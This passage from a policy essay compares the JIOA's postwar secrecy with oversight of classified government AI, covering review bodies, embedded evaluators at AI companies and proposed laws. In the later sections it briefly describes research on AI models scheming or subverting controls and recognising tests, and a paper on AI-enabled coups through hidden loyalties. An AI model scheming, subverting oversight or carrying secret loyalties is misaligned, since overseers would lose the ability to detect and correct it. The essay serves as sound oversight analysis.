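The Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress did at least end. The government published an account of the project within days of Hiroshima, and in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a joint committee to oversee the field. Officials could defend the secrecy as a wartime measure because the war ended and they explained the project. Paperclip, first called Overcast, also began as a wartime measure, but its officers continued it to compete with the Soviet Union. Competition with China over AI has no comparable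 end point at which officials would have to account to Congress.

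## Which checks would have caught the JIOA's failures, and do they exist for AI?

Competition with China may never reach a point where officials have to explain their secret AI work, so checks have to operate while a programme is running. The JIOA lacked such checks in six areas: the wording of the rule on Nazis, the committee's membership, the security reports, the programme's names, reporting to Congress and the release of its files. A partial remedy for each already exists, though mostly outside AI.

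### A rule with a pass mark

Truman's condition depended on the word "nominal", which each official could interpret as he liked, and it provided no lawful way to make exceptions. Officials could fix the first fault by setting a pass mark before they see any test results, and the second by requiring a named official to sign any waiver and setting a date for it to expire.

The 2024 American framework for national security AI had a much clearer test than Paperclip's "nominal". The White House defined a high-impact use as one in which the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, national security, human rights or safety. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against that definition, but they could still argue that an analyst's judgement, not the software, was the principal basis. Trump's June 2026 memorandum almost certainly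 rescinded the framework. The duty to tell Congress about waivers for autonomous weapons survives because it is in a statute.

Setting the pass mark early takes almost no extra time, since somebody eventually has to decide what counts as a pass. It does risk secrecy, because an enemy who knew how often a targeting system could be wrong and still pass might plan around its weaknesses. The government could keep the number secret and still publish that it exists and who set it.

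The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that contains most of its rules on AI, exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The exemption covers contractors as well as governments. It reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. If an agency lends an exempt system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies again. But usually only the agency knows how it uses a secret system, so in practice it decides whether the use is still exclusively for national security. Any check on secret AI in Europe therefore has to come from national law.

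### An outsider who can refuse

Samuel Klaus had no power to stop a case the way the consul in Frankfurt stopped Kurt Blome's. Dutch law gives a three-person committee that kind of power over the country's two intelligence services.

Before one of the services can use an intrusive power, such as hacking or interception, a minister must give permission. The Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), or review committee for the use of powers, then decides whether the permission was lawful. The ruling is binding, according to the TIB's annual report for 2025, and the service normally cannot start without it.

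According to TIB (2025), the committee handled a record 4,445 requests in 2024 without delays, over 30% more than the year before. It found 159 unlawful, usually because the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose (Security Management's *Toename inzet bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*). An approval rate above 96% might mean that the committee is too lenient or that the services no longer send in weak requests, and the figures cannot show which.

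Before parliament passed a temporary law on investigating countries with offensive hacking programmes, both services had described the 2017 intelligence law as a hindrance, according to a letter from the committee to parliament (TIB (2025)). This is consistent with the claim of no delays, because the committee was counting its own turnaround time, while a service also has to prepare each request and do without the powers it is refused.

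The committee decides whether a service may use a power, such as intercepting a cable. Its approval does not show that the AI sorting the messages works properly, and the committee does not seem to have reviewed any AI system as such.

Another Dutch body, the CTIVD, examines the services' work afterwards. In July 2026 it published a report on how they process bulk datasets, which mostly contain data about people of no interest to them. The report found that the services had been careless with personal data, and the interior minister confirmed knowing of this finding when members of parliament asked about it (Heerma, 2026). Ministers accepted most of the recommendations wholly or partly, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Dutch Intelligence Got Caught Feeding Citizen Data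 Into Its Own AI* connects the report to the services' own AI. If that is right, the CTIVD has already done some of the work an AI overseer would do, but a blog's headline is weak evidence.

For secret AI in America, the nearest equivalent would be a small panel, independent of the agency requesting approval, that reviews each high-impact use before it begins and decides whether to approve it. Judging by the Dutch figures, a small body can probably handle many cases, though assessing a model takes longer than assessing a request to tap a phone. A few more people would also know the secret.

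Civil liberties groups have put more weight on testing. In written testimony for a congressional hearing, Laperruque (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that agencies should submit AI to independent testing against high standards, use it only for the tasks it was designed to do, have trained staff operate it, and have a person corroborate its results. Independent testing is the most useful of these ideas in a case like the JIOA's. Human review would have added little, because people reviewed every Paperclip file and many of them wanted to recruit the scientist.

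### Every version of a report

The JIOA could ask for a milder security report and then show other departments only the new one. The report's author can easily prevent this by keeping every version and publishing or filing a list of the changes.

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. The company had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both have an appendix on the differences between them, and METR recommends that readers use the original review.

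If officials had done the same with von Braun, the file would contain the 1947 report, the 1948 report and a page explaining why the conclusion had changed. This practice would not hinder honest corrections. It would require a little extra writing, and the office keeping the versions would need secure storage for documents it was already handling.

Somebody outside the programme has to receive a copy of each version on the day its author finishes it. Keeping every version is not enough if the programme controls who can see them, as the JIOA did.

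### Reviewers who follow the subject

One way to keep track of programmes whose names change is to give each one a permanent number. Another is to let a reviewer examine a whole subject across the government, whatever the programmes are called and whoever funds them.

Canada has such a check in the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which parliament created in 2019. NSIRA can review the national security work of any federal department and is entitled to see almost everything except cabinet secrets. It has begun reviewing how Canadian bodies use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) listed the review as in progress last December, and NSIRA does not seem to have published any findings since.

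A review like this would probably have exposed the JIOA's change of name in 1956, because the reviewers would have asked every department about its recruitment of foreign scientists. It would have missed a programme whose staff denied that it recruited anyone. The review is slow and takes up staff time in the departments, but they can keep using their systems while it runs.

New Zealand has moved more cautiously. The inspector-general who oversees its intelligence agencies (IGIS) proposed a 2023–24 review of their use of AI and produced *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, a survey of rules at home and abroad. In the United States, an intelligence bill from the current Congress assigns the director of national intelligence to review how the intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. That might produce a useful list of systems, but the director coordinates those agencies and so has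 much the same interests as the people being reviewed.

### A report on a fixed date

Nobody has found regular reports from the JIOA to Congress. The Dutch committee must report every year, and in April 2026 it sent its report on the previous year to both chambers of parliament, as article 132 of the intelligence law requires (TIB's *Brief van de Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden* (2026)). The report's figures for requests and refusals identify nobody and reveal no operation. A clerk at the JIOA could have compiled such figures each year in an afternoon.

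Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is made up of members of both houses of parliament, who read secret material and write reports on the intelligence agencies. Before publishing a report, the committee sends it to the prime minister, who must consider whether any of it would harm the agencies' work. By convention the committee asks for a reply within ten days. It sent its report on Iran to Downing Street on 27 March 2025 and asked for an answer by 6 April (ISC (2025)). It published the report on 10 July.

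The ten-day limit is sensible, but it is only a convention. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it before the December election, and the public could not read it until July 2020. So the head of the government under examination controlled when voters saw the results.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does not seem to have published an inquiry into the intelligence agencies' use of AI. It could start one under its existing powers, and a report written after the event would not delay any system. Its past work shows that a committee of nine politicians can read secret papers and report on them publicly.

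### Shorter secrets

Under the current American rule, a classified test report would normally stay secret for 25 years, half as long as Benjamin Shute's warning about the JIOA did.

Officials have less reason for such long delays with AI, because a model can be out of date within months, while the scientists' skills stayed useful for decades. After five years, a government could usually publish that a system had failed a test, that somebody had revised the report, and which official had approved the system's use. It could keep the test questions and the technical weakness secret for longer, since a newer model trained in a similar way may have the same weakness.

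A partial release can also show readers where text is missing. The British committee marks its deletions with asterisks, but a foreign intelligence service can see them too, and may guess the missing words from the surrounding text.

No government seems to have adopted a five-year limit for AI test results. The nearest working example of quicker disclosure is in private companies.

### Could the new evaluators do classified work?

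In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Six people from METR began working there the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

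Anthropic gave the team equipment, desks and access to internal tools but kept the right to require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

The distinction between redacting evidence and vetoing a conclusion soon mattered. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers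 therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which readers of JIOA certificates did not.

OpenAI agreed narrower terms with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements, which include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will examine:

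- whether training rewards a model for subverting controls
- whether tests can bring out such behaviour
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

The most detailed public terms are for a six-week pilot, starting this month, that places staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, at OpenAI. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

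OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access falls short of that level. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but thinks Altman has retreated from the pledge.

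Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR's access makes it a real check, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, and comparing METR to bank supervisors overstates its power, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But access can be useful even without authority, since Klaus would have learned a great deal from six weeks in the JIOA's file room even if he had no power to act on what he found.

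Anthropic and OpenAI could not extend these agreements to classified work by themselves, because the government decides who may read its secrets. An agency would have to sponsor the evaluators for security clearances and agree that they needed to see the programme. Some evaluators already restrict access to information in a similar way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models that only the researchers directly involved may discuss. So the evaluators' habits would not be the main obstacle, though their offices and computers would have to meet government standards.

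The larger problem is that the company could still redact the findings to protect its trade secrets, and the agency could also remove anything it considered properly classified. People with access to the most sensitive secrets usually also sign agreements to submit their writing for review before publication. METR has the right to announce that its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, but under these rules it might need the agency's permission to do so, since the model's existence could itself be secret. A model built only for a classified network would also resemble the internal models that Transluce may not publish anything about.

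An evaluator in that position would need a reader whom neither the company nor the agency could choose. OpenAI's board committee has roughly that role for Transluce's findings. For a government programme, a law could require that the complete report go to the defence or intelligence committees of Congress on the day the evaluator signs it. A public version could follow later, with the redactions marked. The law would also have to stop the agency from withdrawing the evaluator's clearance because it disliked the findings. That would be hard to prevent, because the motive is hard to prove.

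### Proposals for new rules

The 2025 and 2026 proposals for AI in general address parts of this problem. Apollo Research warned in 2025 that almost nobody governed the use of powerful AI inside the companies that build it. Its later article, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), explains that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late because some of the worst failures could happen while staff are already using the model internally. The risk also depends on the monitoring and procedures around a model, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

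This applies even more strongly to classified work, because a model adapted for a secret network may never be released publicly, and a rule that requires testing before release would then never apply to it. Apollo's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees is a good one for companies, but it has the clearance problem described above.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) address a more extreme danger in *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that very capable AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the best tools for hacking and strategy to themselves. The paper recommends setting rules against misuse, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, giving several groups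 of people access, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The scenario is speculative because it depends on AI that can do the work of large numbers of people, but the remedies are useful even if it never happens. The JIOA's officers also gained from exclusive access, on a far smaller scale, when they kept the recruits' names from the State Department and the FBI. The Pentagon already buys from several suppliers, which makes it easier to reject a bad model. This does not let anyone outside the Pentagon see the tests, so it cannot replace an independent audit.

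Amodei's November outline of a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes furthest towards compulsory checks. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of development. A law could require companies to give evaluators access instead of leaving it to the company's discretion, which would answer Gyges's best objection. It would also partly answer Karpf (2026), who asked in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

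A law covering AI companies would still leave a gap if it didn't extend to classified networks. An evaluator might approve a model at Anthropic or OpenAI, and an agency might then retrain it on secret data. Unless Congress required a second test after any such change, nobody outside the agency would have to examine the version in use. Congress could also copy the EU's exemption, and the agencies would probably ask it to.

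Legislation may become easier to pass in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill but may meet resistance from the White House. A requirement to report to congressional committees may have a better chance than a licensing system, because Congress has often attached reporting requirements to defence bills that the president wants to sign.

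### A failed test, followed twice

Suppose a contractor on a secret programme adapts a commercial model to recognise military vehicles in drone footage. The programme's rule allows the model to mistake at most 2 in 100 civilian vehicles for military ones. The agency's test team finds 6 mistakes in 100. A military command wants the model within a month, so the programme office sends the report back and asks the team to leave out the night footage. The second report shows 2 mistakes, and the model passes.

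The request might be reasonable, for example if the command flies its drones only by day, but oversight depends on whether anyone outside the programme would learn of the change in time to ask about it.

| Step | Under the JIOA's procedure | With the remedies in place |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | The report goes only to the programme office | The team sends the same report to the programme office and an outside inspector. **The failure surfaces here** |
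| The office asks for a revision | It writes to the team, and no other department sees the letter | It gives its reason in writing, and the inspector gets a copy |
| The team writes a second report | Other departments see only the second report | Both reports stay on file with a list of changes. **The missing night footage surfaces here** |
| Someone approves the model | The office certifies that it has found nothing to show the model is unsafe | A panel reads both reports and can have a second team repeat the test on an identical copy |
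| The command insists | The passing report makes a waiver unnecessary | A named official signs a waiver with an end date, and Congress's defence committees get notice. **The decision surfaces here** |
| The programme gets a new name | The old file becomes hard to find | The number stays the same, and the yearly report counts the waiver |
| The public finds out | By chance, perhaps decades later | After five years, without the technical details |

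Under the JIOA's procedure, nobody has to destroy the first report. It can stay in the agency's own files, as the one on Theodor Zobel did, while every other department relies on the second. If the model then mistakes a bus for an army truck at night, investigators will find a certificate stating that it passed.

With the remedies in place, the panel could allow the model for daytime flights only, and the command would still have it within the month. Sending copies takes minutes, repeating the test might take a week, and the panel's decision might take another. If the command urgently needed the model at night, the waiver would let it use the model before the panel had finished, but a person would have to take responsibility for the 6 mistakes out of 100. The programme would be less secret, because the inspector, the panel, the second team and some members of Congress would know about it.

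A determined programme office could still get round these checks. It could ask the team for an informal trial before the official test, learn that the model fails at night and then order a test that contains only daytime footage. The inspector would see a single report with no revisions. To catch this, the team would have to register each test and its footage with the inspector before running the model, much as medical researchers register a drug trial before they enrol patients. The model's usage logs would also have to be stored automatically where neither the programme office nor the contractor could edit them, so that the inspector could find unregistered trials.
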